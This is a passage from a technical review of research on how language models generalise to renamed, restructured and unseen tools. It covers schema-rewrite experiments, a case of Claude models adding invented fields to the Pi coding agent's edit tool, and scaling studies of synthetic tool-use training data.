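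### How far the sandbox results extend

The OpenAgent sandbox is close to a worst case for memorisation because each tool keeps the same name and behaviour throughout training, so the model can learn to ignore the descriptions. In Tang and colleagues' ToolAlpaca experiment, performance on unseen tools improved as the number of training tools grew, which suggests that a more varied catalogue would do less harm. The starting model also scored only 29.3% on these questions, which left plenty of room for improvement even on altered tools.

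Lv and colleagues checked one tool outside the sandbox. They replaced the distance calculator with a commercial driving-distance API, retrained both models and found the same trends. This makes it unlikely that the artificial responses caused the results, but it doesn't show whether the trends would hold for another model or a larger catalogue.

Many other models share this weakness with names. When Qi and colleagues replaced the correct tool with an equivalent under a different name, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong tool choices rose from 22.7% to 50.4%, and Qwen 3.5 9B's from 19.4% to 47.5%. Four stronger recent models had rates of 3.9% to 8.6% before the change and 19.6% to 31.4% after it. None of these models had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tools. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), which proposes renaming tools to suit the model, and *Live API-Bench* (2025) also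 report that models without such fine-tuning do worse when tool names are uninformative.

Fine-tuning on the original names can make a model worse at choosing renamed tools. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with Gorilla's training method, which cut its wrong choices from 22.7% to 13.2% when tools kept their original names but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% when tools were renamed. In the sandbox, no final model did worse than its starting model on renamed tools.

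They also retested RoTTuning on the same Llama model. It lowered the error rate on renamed tools from 50.4% to 35.3%. But it raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.2% when only the descriptions changed, and from 38.0% to 43.1% when the list included tools with confusingly similar names. RoTTuning's training data contained neither kind of change. A developer who trains on altered tools should therefore test the model on kinds of alteration that the training left out.

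Training on altered data can sometimes help a model handle kinds of failure it did not see in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on examples with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. On unaltered requests, its accuracy was 64.3%, about the same as the 63.8% of a model trained on clean examples. The altered examples included no failures while a tool was running, such as timeouts, but training on them still removed about 27% of the accuracy loss that such failures cause.

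## The same action behind a different interface: 32 schemas and the Pi edit tool

Companies change the structure of their tools as well as the names, for example by combining several small tools into a large one or by adding a confirmation step. The model can still take the same actions, but it has to write them differently. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affect eleven models.

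### One order, three interfaces

Suppose a shop has a tool called `modify_order`, and a customer wants three mugs instead of two on order A31. With the tool's original interface, which Liu and colleagues call the native schema, the model makes one call:

```json
{"name": "modify_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A31", "item": "mug", "quantity": 3}}
```

The shop could instead merge all its tools into one, called `execute`. The name of the action then becomes an argument, and a prefix shows which action each of the other arguments belongs to:

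```json
{"name": "execute",
 "arguments": {"operation": "modify_order",
               "modify_order::order_id": "A31",
               "modify_order::item": "mug",
               "modify_order::quantity": 3}}
```

With a third interface, the model opens a transaction, writes each value separately and then commits the change:

```text
begin_modify_order()                                     (returns "t5")
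set_modify_order_order_id(txn_id="t5", order_id="A31")
set_modify_order_item(txn_id="t5", item="mug")
set_modify_order_quantity(txn_id="t5", quantity=3)
commit_modify_order(txn_id="t5")
```

All three have the same effect on the order. In the experiment, a program translates every call back into the native action and runs it. If a call doesn't follow the current schema, the model gets an error message and can try again. An attempt succeeds only if the actions that ran match the reference answer exactly.

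Liu and colleagues wrote 168 tools for 12 invented domains, such as a thermostat, a calendar and a robot vacuum cleaner. They used nine kinds of rewrite, called operators, to produce 31 alternatives to the native schema. Before testing any model, they ran the reference solutions through the rewritten schemas to check that they produced the same actions. The 2,748 test requests each need one to six calls, and most include irrelevant chatter.

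### Which rewrites do harm

Nine open models took the test with all 32 schemas. Seven are older models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 families, and two are from the newer Qwen3.5 family. The table gives the main effect of each operator compared with the native schema:

| Operator | What changes | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Several tools become one | Median loss of 19 points with one tool per domain |
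| Split | One tool becomes several, such as one for small quantities and one for large | Little change for most models |
| Nest | The arguments move into an inner object | At most 4 points |
| Rename | `modify_order` becomes `shop_modify_order` or `fn_83b2` | With random names, at most 3 points for eight models and 27 for one |
| Strip descriptions | Only names and types remain | At most 4 points |
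| Reorder arguments | `quantity` comes before `order_id` | At most 4 points |
| Transaction | One call becomes several | Large losses for most of the older models |
| Reference resolution | The model first exchanges a value such as "mug" for a code | No loss for models that manage the extra call |
| Schema discovery | The model has to request the list of actions before using them | Six of the seven older models score between 3% and 29% |

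Superficial changes to a tool are mostly harmless, but changing how many tools or calls an action involves can severely reduce success. Across all the models and schemas, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%.

The small effect of random names is surprising after the OpenAgent results. Only Qwen2.5-7B lost heavily, falling from 54% to 27%, and Lv and colleagues fine-tuned this same model in their sandbox. The 14B version lost only 3 points, and the 32B version lost none. Some of the sensitivity to names in the sandbox may therefore be a weakness of that model. When Liu and colleagues randomised the names, they also kept the descriptions, which their other models evidently used.

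With merged tools, the result depends on how the tool takes its arguments. The flat form is the one in the `execute` example. In the nested form, all the arguments for all the operations share one inner object. In the union form, each operation has its own object, and the model fills in exactly one of them. These are the success rates, in per cent, when each domain has a single merged tool:

| Model | Native | Flat | Nested | Union |
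|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 36 | 32 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | 75 | 43 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | 83 | 20 | 82 |

No form works for every model. Gemma fails completely with the flat form but does almost as well with the union form as with separate tools. Larger models don't always do better either, since the 30B Qwen3 model does much worse than the 4B one with the flat form.

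Every model, including the newest, does badly with the nested form, but it may not be a fair equivalent of the other forms. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the shared object lists the arguments without showing which operation each one belongs to. The nested schemas are also much shorter, at about 830 tokens compared with 1,300 for the flat form and 1,815 for the union form. Although a program can translate a nested call back without loss, the model seems to have less information for writing one, so missing documentation could explain part of the 64-point drop for Qwen3.5-27B.

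A similar problem affects the results for the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each ran the test once, with 13 of the schemas, and each model's success varied by 32 points depending on the schema. Both did worst with two schemas that present all 168 actions at once, instead of the 13 to 18 in one domain. Apart from that, one of the two schemas only adds a prefix to each tool's name.

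Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen3-4B. Showing it all 168 tools under their original names lowered its success rate from 77% to 71%, and adding the prefixes lowered it by only one more point. If the closed models behave similarly, much of their variation comes from having more tools to choose from, not from the interface's structure. The closed models handled transactions and schema discovery well, unlike most of the older open models.

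If a company does want to merge tools, it should put related ones together. Liu and colleagues merged the 168 tools into 12 in several ways. Llama succeeded on 61% of requests when each merged tool covered one domain, and on 14% when the groups were random but the same sizes. The names of the merged tools made little difference.

### The right action in the wrong form

Many of the failures with merged tools were errors in how the model wrote the call. Qwen3-4B typically called `set_thermostat` directly instead of calling `execute`, the only available tool, with `set_thermostat` as the operation. The harness rejected 66% of its calls. When Liu and colleagues had the harness accept such calls and run the intended action, success rose by 38 points for Qwen3-4B and by 69 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, bringing both models almost back to their native scores.

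The name `set_thermostat` appears in the prompt's list of operations, so the models didn't need to remember it from training. They had learned the more general habit of calling an action by its own name. A model can therefore generalise well to new tools and still fail when one has an unusual structure.

Newer models are less prone to this. The two Qwen3.5 models almost never wrote a correct action in the wrong form, and they scored between 75% and 84% on the multi-call interfaces that most of the older models failed on.

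One of the two, Qwen3.5-27B, was far less robust on existing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools in BFCL's multi-turn tasks, two domains of τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), AutomationBench and MCP-Atlas. With merged tools, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 73% to about 6% on BFCL, although the same kind of merge had lowered its score by one point in the invented domains. This time the harness dropped any call that broke the schema, with no error message or second attempt. The tasks were also different, so the results don't show how much of the fall came from the lack of feedback. Removing the descriptions lowered the model's BFCL score by 23 points, far more than in the invented domains, where the tools' names were clear enough without them.

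### Training on one schema and on seven

Liu and colleagues also tried to train the weakness away. They used 2,000 requests from eight of the domains to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, with either SFT (through LoRA) or GRPO. One version of the data used only the native schema. The other rotated through seven schemas, including the native one, merged tools, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery. The table shows the resulting success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

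| Schema in the test | Starting model | SFT, native | SFT, mixed | GRPO, native | GRPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| One merged tool per domain | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| All 168 actions in 12 merged tools | 66 | 40 | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | 64 | 73 | 83 | 88 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

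GRPO on the native schema improved the model in every row, so by that measure it generalised. But the gap between the native schema and schema discovery only narrowed from 70 points to 69, and more training on one schema barely helped with the harder schemas. GRPO on mixed schemas improved schema discovery by 68 points.

SFT on the native schema also lowered success in some cases, by 26 points with the 12 merged tools, 13 with reference resolution and 10 with transactions.

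Mixed SFT restored performance on the hard schemas but lost an average of 8 points on the native one, where scores ranged from 42% to 84% across random seeds. All the models in the table were trained on stiff, template-like requests but tested on conversational ones. When Liu and colleagues rephrased the SFT requests in everyday language, average success with 2,000 examples rose from 47% to 70%. Better data could therefore remove much of SFT's disadvantage, as *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* found in other tasks.

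Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the calling convention achieved some of the same improvement without any training. It raised success by 45 points with schema discovery and 28 with merged tools, but by only 6 with transactions, where GRPO added 34. The models may be able to run a transaction in principle but fail to track it over several calls.

GRPO succeeded only when the model was allowed to drift far from its starting point. In an earlier mixture of six schemas, even a small penalty for drift cut the final score on schema discovery from 75% to 25%. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, a model forgets more the further it drifts. The native score didn't fall here, but the tests cover only tool use, so the model may have lost other abilities.

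### New tools in a familiar form, and new forms

Four of the domains were missing from the training data, so their tools were unseen in the usual sense. The GRPO model applied much of what it had learned to these tools, keeping 65% of its training-domain improvement on transactions and 71% on schema discovery. The SFT model kept 43% and 67%.

New forms were much harder. Liu and colleagues trained another model with SFT on seven kinds of change and tested it on others:

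| Change in the test | Average gain over the starting model, in points |
|---|---|
| Seen in training | 14.6 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | 11.2 |
| A new combination of trained changes | 8.8 |
| A new kind of split or merge | −2.4 |
| New structures covering whole domains | 1.2 |

The last row includes schema discovery, on which the starting model scored only 7%, so a high starting score can't explain the lack of improvement.

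The improvements mostly disappeared on the existing benchmarks. After mixed GRPO, scores rose by an average of 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the trained schemas and by 0.003 for the untrained ones. Both figures exclude the native schema, whose score changed by between −0.10 and +0.12, depending on the benchmark. These results come from one training run of a small model, and some of its starting scores were close to zero, so they are weak evidence of what a larger model could learn. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on an unusual interface should use realistic tasks as well as the right schema.

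### The Pi edit tool

The largest commercial models train on far more data than this, but they can still fail on an unfamiliar structure. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes a case involving Pi, an open-source coding agent that works with models from several companies. Pi's tool for editing files takes a path and a list of replacements. In simplified form, its schema is:

```json
{
  "name": "edit",
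  "parameters": {
    "path": "string",
    "edits": [{"oldText": "string", "newText": "string"}]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added a field that doesn't exist. A failing call might look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "loans.py",
  "edits": [{"oldText": "days = 14",
             "newText": "days = 21",
             "requireUnique": true}]
}
```

Pi rejects such a call and asks the model to try again. The invented field varied between failures, and Ronacher lists more than a dozen, including `type`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. In the failed calls he inspected, the old and new text were exactly right, so the model had chosen the correct edit and then made the call invalid by adding a field at the end.

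Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake, but none of the older Claude models did. The models for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, didn't either, although Ronacher couldn't test the newest one.

A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the fault. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When Opus 4.8 continued that user's session, about 20% of its attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate, but it also shortened the prompt, so either change could be responsible. Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to use constrained decoding, eliminated the errors in his runs.

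The 20% comes from one session, and Ronacher doesn't give the number of runs. It is also the failure rate for attempts, not tasks, since the model can usually correct the call. Liu and colleagues' main test would barely detect this fault, because a model that recovers from a rejected call can still get full marks.

### A forgiving harness as the cause

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in its own coding agent, Claude Code, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flat structure, with `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`. It also tolerates many mistakes. According to *Better Models*, which draws on the program's compressed code, Claude Code accepts alternative parameter names, repairs broken characters and silently discards unknown fields.

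If RL takes place in such a harness, a call with a stray field still completes the task and earns its reward, so training doesn't discourage it. The model may also learn that an edit can end with one optional field. In Pi's schema it has no trained name for that field, so it makes one up each time. The position of the invented fields is consistent with this: they appear just after long replacement text, when the model has to either close the object or add another field.

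This account is plausible, but it combines two causes, the harness's tolerance and the habit of using one particular edit tool. A researcher could separate them by using RL to train copies of an open model on the same editing tasks, one in a harness that discards unknown fields and another in a harness that rejects them. If tolerance is the cause, only the first copy should invent fields in Pi's tool. A third copy, trained in the tolerant harness on several edit tools with different structures, would show whether variety prevents the habit.

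Liu and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first of these comparisons. They trained Qwen3-4B on transactions and tested it on schema discovery, which it hadn't been trained on. The model reached 49% when the training harness rejected malformed calls, but about 8%, almost the same as before training, when the harness ran the intended action anyway. This fits the idea that a model doesn't learn to follow schemas if the harness accepts malformed calls during training.

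But each result comes from a single run. Another run also rejected malformed calls but gave no partial credit, and it reached only 11%. The difference between 49% and 8% could therefore depend on other settings or on chance.

The grid gives less support to the idea that practice with one tool is harmful by itself. GRPO on the native schema alone didn't lower the score on any of the twelve main schemas. But the harness in that experiment rejected malformed calls, and the training was tiny compared with Anthropic's. SFT on one schema did make the model worse with other schemas.

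Nesting alone is also an unlikely explanation for the Pi fault. In the grid, moving the arguments into an inner object lowered no model's score by more than 4 points. Pi's tool is more demanding, since the inner object sits in a list and can contain hundreds of tokens of program code. A further test could give Claude a nested list unrelated to editing, such as calendar entries with long notes. If the model invented fields there too, a habit from Claude Code's edit tool would be a poor explanation.

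The nested list was probably new to the older Claude models too. pi-mono's *Changelog* (2026), which records changes to Pi's code, shows that by late March 2026 the nested list had replaced an earlier schema that allowed only one edit per call. Models released before the change are very unlikely to have been trained on the nested list, yet they used it correctly. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't cause the fault, and something else must have changed in the newer models. Ronacher recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted to other edit tools exceptionally well.

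A fault in the software that serves a model can also look like a fault in the model. In *Deterministic editToolCall JSON parse failure on cursor-agent*, a user of another coding agent, Cursor, reported that a missing comma made every file edit by Claude Opus 4.7 unreadable when the model ran on Amazon's servers, while identical calls succeeded on Google's. This fault can't explain the Pi calls, which were readable and contained meaningful field names, but a comparison between old and new models should still use the same host for both.

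### Tools that developers train their models on

Anthropic trains Claude on fixed schemas, including one for a text editor. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lists different versions of that schema for different generations of models, so a developer who switches from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to a Claude 4 model is supposed to switch tool versions too.

Claude Code doesn't use the documented editor, though. Its edit tool does accept the documented parameter name `old_str` as an alternative to its own `old_string`. So a developer who follows the documentation may not get the interface that the newest models handle best.

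Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that OpenAI has also described training its models to use its own editing tool, `apply_patch` in Codex. Its format differs from Claude's search-and-replace. He asks whether independent agents such as Pi should now include several edit tools and choose one to suit the model.

That might work for editing files, which every coding agent does in a similar way. It is less useful for custom APIs, because no developer has trained a model on a company's loan system. The company could at least avoid unusual structures where it has a choice.

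Anthropic has said little that would confirm or refute Ronacher's explanation. In July 2026, Willison interviewed two members of the Claude Code team (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). They said that they work closely with the researchers who train the models, but did not say that the models train in Claude Code. One of them, Cat Wu, said that Claude Code keeps its file-editing tool mainly to show users each change, and that the team could probably remove it without harm. They did not discuss the Pi report.

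It is also unclear whether later models still invent fields. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), which collects Pi's announcements, includes a fix from 25 November for Anthropic tools that don't use strict mode. Pi therefore still sends Claude at least some tools without that protection. Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be, so strict mode isn't always available.

Ronacher's tests have also become harder to repeat. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces restrictions on changing the messages, tools or system prompt around Claude's reasoning in the middle of a conversation. The restrictions are meant to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. They apply to new accounts for models such as Opus 5.5, and to all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still permits some adjustments, but testers might not be able to replay a saved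 session with a different edit tool, and the fault didn't appear in fresh sessions.

### Repairing calls and testing schemas

A harness can repair calls instead of rejecting them. Pi already adjusts a model's arguments before checking them, to support sessions that began with the old edit tool. The same mechanism could remove invented fields.

Dropping an unknown field like `requireUnique` would usually be harmless, but dropping other fields could change the meaning of a call. Suppose a model adds `"preview": true` to a `renew_loan` call to check the new due date before committing. A harness that drops the field will extend the loan. For tools that change something, returning an error is safer, even though it requires another call.

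Both cases also suggest that testing a tool with a few isolated calls isn't enough. Ronacher saw no errors until he continued a long session. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure in 97% of simple test calls but succeeded on only 28% of the real requests.

Liu and colleagues looked for a way to find out which schemas suit a model with less testing. They ranked the schemas by the model's success on a small sample of requests and compared this with the ranking from the full test. The rank correlation was 0.81 with 100 requests per schema and 0.72 with 36 (1 would mean an identical order). It fell to 0.57 when they used 36 simple instructions written from the schema without any knowledge of the real requests. A company about to reorganise its API could therefore learn a good deal by running about a hundred typical requests through each version.

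The test should be repeated after any fine-tuning. On the existing benchmarks, the model trained with mixed schemas followed the correct procedure in at least 97% of isolated calls, but its scores on whole tasks barely improved.

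## How varied training data must be: the SynthAPI scaling study

Tang and colleagues' ToolAlpaca experiment, with up to 400 tools, suggested that training on more tools helps a model use unseen ones. In October 2026, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They fine-tuned 849 models on different subsets of 458,752 artificial tasks and measured how well the models used unseen apps.

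### Writing an app, a task and a check

The SynthAPI pipeline uses a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to write almost everything. Starting from a category such as shopping, music or finance, the model invents an app and lists what a user can do in it. It then writes the structure of the app's database, followed by the tools, which are Python functions that read or change the data. The 64 finished apps contain 10,472 APIs, with a median of 144 per app.

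A task might be to buy a red mug. The model writes the instruction, a program that checks whether the task is complete, and a starting database that contains a red mug and the user's account. It can add distractors, such as similar products and old orders. Finally, it writes a solution that uses only the app's tools. The pipeline keeps the task if the check fails on the starting database and passes after the solution runs. This removes impossible tasks and tasks that are already complete, but a check could still be too lenient, for example by accepting a mug of any colour.

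Running RL 849 times would have cost too much, so Szot and colleagues used SFT. A large open model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and they used its first success as the training example. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### Tools for finding tools

An app with 144 tools would fill a prompt with schemas, so SynthAPI leaves them out. Instead, the model gets four fixed tools, three of which help it to find others. If the library were one of the apps, extending a loan might look like this:

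```python
print(list_apps())
print(list_tools(app="library"))
print(get_tool_documentation(app="library", tool="renew_loan"))
renew_loan(loan_id="L-2047", days=14)
complete_task()
```

The model writes a few lines at a time, reading the results before continuing. The prompt forbids it from calling a tool before reading the documentation, so the training examples demonstrate the habit of reading the documentation first with thousands of different tools. A model with this habit should also notice when the library changes what `days` means, if the documentation reflects the change.

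The four tools matter for transfer because Szot and colleagues also made every benchmark accessible through them, using the same prompt as in training. The models therefore used new tools through a familiar interface. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with rewritten schemas, that was much easier than using a new interface. A company could get the same advantage by making its own APIs accessible through the same four tools. Szot and colleagues didn't test the trained models in a harness that lists all the schemas in the prompt.

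### Few apps for small budgets, many for large ones

Four settings describe each training set:

- A is the number of apps.
- T is the number of task instructions per app.
- S is the number of different starting databases per instruction.
- D is the amount of data in each database, where 1 means only what the task needs and higher values add distractors.

The number of training tasks is A × T × S. D makes the tasks harder without adding to their number.

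Szot and colleagues combined each model's results on AppWorld and on four new SynthAPI apps into a score, P, which is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the best result any model in the study reached.

The best number of apps rose with the number of tasks. For the 9B model, with S and D held fixed, 8 apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The best number of databases per instruction also rose: one up to 512 tasks, two up to 4,096, and four beyond that. A developer with only a few hundred examples should therefore concentrate them on a few apps.

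Szot and colleagues summarise these results in a formula:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling on the score, and it rises whenever A, S or D doubles. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches with T instructions per app. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each model size. For the 9B model, c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46.

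With these constants, one database per instruction (S = 1) and moderate distractors (D = 2), the formula reproduces the change from few apps to many:

| Training tasks | Predicted P, 8 apps | Predicted P, 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

With 512 tasks, 64 apps get only eight instructions each, too few for the model to come near the higher ceiling.

The formula also predicts larger runs fairly well. Szot and colleagues fitted it to the three quarters of the runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the rest, some of which took 16 times as much compute as any in the fit. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

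The study's range limits what the formula can show. It doesn't show what 500 apps would achieve, because no training set had more than 64 apps and P can't exceed the best result observed. At the low end, eight average apps already contain about 1,300 APIs, which is far more variety than the 12 tools in the OpenAgent sandbox.

### Two recipes with 32,768 tasks each

The main practical test compares two recipes that each produce 32,768 tasks. The first has A = 32, T = 1,024, S = 1 and D = 2. The second has A = 64, T = 128, S = 4 and D = 4, so it has an eighth as many instructions per app but more of everything else.

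For the 9B model, the formula gives:

| | A·S·D | Ceiling | Share reached | Predicted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 64 | 0.762 | 0.985 | 0.75 |
| Second recipe | 1,024 | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.83 |

The second recipe has too few instructions per app to get quite as close to its maximum performance as the first does, but its maximum is so much higher that it should still perform better.

Szot and colleagues then tested both recipes on three existing benchmarks. AppWorld contains 457 APIs in nine simulated apps, and its harder "challenge" set has 417 tasks. The multi-turn part of BFCL has 129 APIs and 800 tasks, and some of the tasks leave out a tool or a parameter. ASTRA-Bench has only 27 APIs, but its 939 tasks involve a lot of personal information about the user. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for a model trained on four passes through the full dataset.

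| Benchmark | Model | Before training | First recipe | Second recipe | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, challenge | 4B | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 9B | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 27B | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 4B | 27.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 9B | 39.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27B | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
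| ASTRA-Bench | 4B | 57.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 9B | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 27B | 80.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

The second recipe did better in all nine rows, by an average of 2.5 points. This advantage is small compared with the effect of training at all. On AppWorld, the first recipe doubled the 9B model's score.

Adding more tasks also helped, even without new tools. The full dataset has the same 64 apps as the second recipe but 14 times as many tasks, and training on it raised the 9B model's AppWorld score by another 21 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra passes through the data.

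Both recipes sometimes made a model worse. The 27B model scored lower on ASTRA-Bench, and both models scored lower on AppWorld's easier "normal" set. On that set, the 27B model fell from 81.8% to 78.6% with the first recipe and 81.0% with the second, while the 4B model fell from 47.5% to 39.3% and 47.0%, respectively. Only the full dataset improved both models on that set. Training on even tens of thousands of varied tasks can therefore damage skills that a good starting model already has.

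### Did the variety of tools cause the gain?

The two recipes don't isolate the effect of more tools. The second has twice as many apps, but also four times as many databases per instruction and more distractors in each. Under the formula, keeping the 32,768 tasks and doubling only the number of apps would raise the predicted P from 0.75 to 0.78. Keeping the first recipe's apps and tasks and making only the databases harder would raise it about as much, to 0.79.

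But the formula can't be used to tell which matters more, because A, S and D share one constant, so doubling any of them has the same effect on the predicted ceiling. The earlier experiment provides better evidence because it changed only the division between apps and tasks, and more apps did help once the budget was large enough. The score P also favours hard databases, since the four new SynthAPI apps that contribute to it all use the highest setting of D.

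Part of the gain over the starting model may come from learning the interface or other habits specific to SynthAPI. On the four new SynthAPI apps, the 9B model succeeded in 1.5% of tasks before training and 56.0% after the first recipe. It probably already had some ability with unfamiliar tools, because it had scored 71.8% on ASTRA-Bench through the same interface before any training. SynthAPI's tasks may have their own conventions that a model learns quickly, which would also explain why the formula predicts a P of 0.60 after only 512 tasks in eight apps. This can't explain the difference between the recipes, though, since both taught the same interface.

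All the apps also come from one pipeline and one model, which probably names parameters and structures data in similar ways across apps. Szot and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for other pipelines. They repeated one part of the study with SimSAT, an earlier dataset in which a language model simulates the responses of 50 apps. With up to 512 tasks, training on 8 or 16 apps generally worked better than training on 32, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps worked better than 16. These results support the general pattern, but they cover too narrow a range to test the formula.

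AppWorld's apps are also new only in a limited sense. They include a shop, a music player and a payment service, so they largely belong to categories that SynthAPI covers. None of the SynthAPI tasks involves a user who answers questions or changes their mind. The study reports no success rates on the training apps, so the gap in success rate between seen and unseen tools is unknown.

### Datasets that left models worse off

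Training on other tool-use datasets often hurt performance. These are the AppWorld success rates, in per cent, after training on each one. The figures for ToolACE, ToolAlpaca and SimSAT come from the SimSAT paper.

| Model and test set | Before training | ToolACE | ToolAlpaca | Nemotron-Agentic | SimSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, normal | 47.5 | 20.2 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 66.8 |
| 4B, challenge | 14.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 58.8 |
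| 9B, normal | 45.4 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 31.9 | 74.5 |
| 9B, challenge | 26.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 65.4 |

Nvidia's Nemotron-Agentic dataset has 335,000 examples. Training on it also lowered both models' scores on ASTRA-Bench and cut the 4B model's BFCL score from 27.3% to 15.9%, though the 9B model's BFCL score hardly changed.

Szot and colleagues blame Nemotron's short and fairly simple tasks, and the table supports this explanation. SimSAT's tasks are long, like AppWorld's. Simulation can't explain the difference between SimSAT and the rest, because a language model makes up the tools' responses in all four datasets. A lack of tools isn't a good explanation either, since ToolAlpaca has 426, more than DIVE, a more successful dataset described below. A model trained only on short tasks may learn to stop early, however many tools they involve.

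The format may also have contributed. The tests required Python code, and a model that had just trained on thousands of calls in another format might have struggled to write it. Retesting the Nemotron models in the format of their training data would show how much of the loss came from the change in format, but nobody has done this.

### DIVE: 12,000 varied examples against 48,000 narrow ones

Other researchers have compared variety and quantity more directly, though with fewer settings under control. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, used 373 real tools for web search, programming, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Whereas ToolBench started with a request and then made the tool calls, DIVE has a model first run tools on a subject, such as a particular drug, and then write a question that the results answer. Each question therefore has a known answer and at least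 one way to reach it.

The SynthAPI study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 48,000 such examples and then trained it with GRPO on 3,200 tasks. The model's average score on nine outside benchmarks rose by 22 points. The average gain was about 27 points on the five benchmarks that use general tools such as web search, which the training data also included, and about 16 points on the four that require unseen, specialised tools. On Toolathlon, which has 604 tools, the score rose only from 0.9% to 8.3%.

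To separate variety from quantity, Chen and colleagues kept one training set at 12,000 examples and widened its tools from one specialist domain to four. They expanded another from 12,000 to 48,000 examples but used only web search and browsing. The smaller, varied set did better across the outside benchmarks. They also expanded a set of finance examples, either with new combinations of the same finance tools or with tools from other domains. The new combinations gave a small improvement that soon levelled off, while tools from other domains kept improving the results.

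Some of this advantage probably comes from overlap in subject matter. Three of the nine benchmarks cover finance or medicine, as did many of the varied examples, whereas the narrow set had no specialised tools. A cleaner comparison would leave finance and medicine out of the training data.

Narrow training also lowered performance. WebExplorer-8B, trained for web research from the same starting model, averaged 5.8 points below that model on the four benchmarks with specialised tools. Most of the loss came from a test with medical records, where it scored 17.8%, compared with 38.4% for the starting model.

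### ScaleEnv: variety with a fixed number of tasks

Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEnv*, trained with RL instead of SFT. Language models built 16 artificial domains, such as job seeking and pet care, each with about 50 tools and a database. Tu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and tested them on two benchmarks from other domains, τ²-Bench and VitaBench. These are the success rates on τ²-Bench, in per cent:

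| Domain | 8B, before | 8B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 38.4 | 50.9 | 59.5 | 63.6 |
| Airline | 30.5 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Telecom | 21.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 30.9 |

The larger model gained less and didn't improve at all in the airline domain, perhaps because it had less to learn from synthetic tasks.

They also varied the number of domains from 2 to 16 while keeping the number of tasks at 1,024. Performance on both benchmarks rose with each increase and had not levelled off at 16. This agrees with SynthAPI's formula, which at that budget predicts a slightly higher score for 16 apps than for 8. Two different sets of four domains gave almost the same average on VitaBench, 13.8% and 13.3%, up from 9.8%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice. (The two sets do share one domain, job seeking.)

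Tu and colleagues also found that variety helps little if the tools don't work. They trained the 8B model on tasks that nobody had run, so a task might ask for a refund on an order that didn't exist. The average gain on τ²-Bench fell from 8.4 points to 2.4.

### GenTool: weak tools and strong ones

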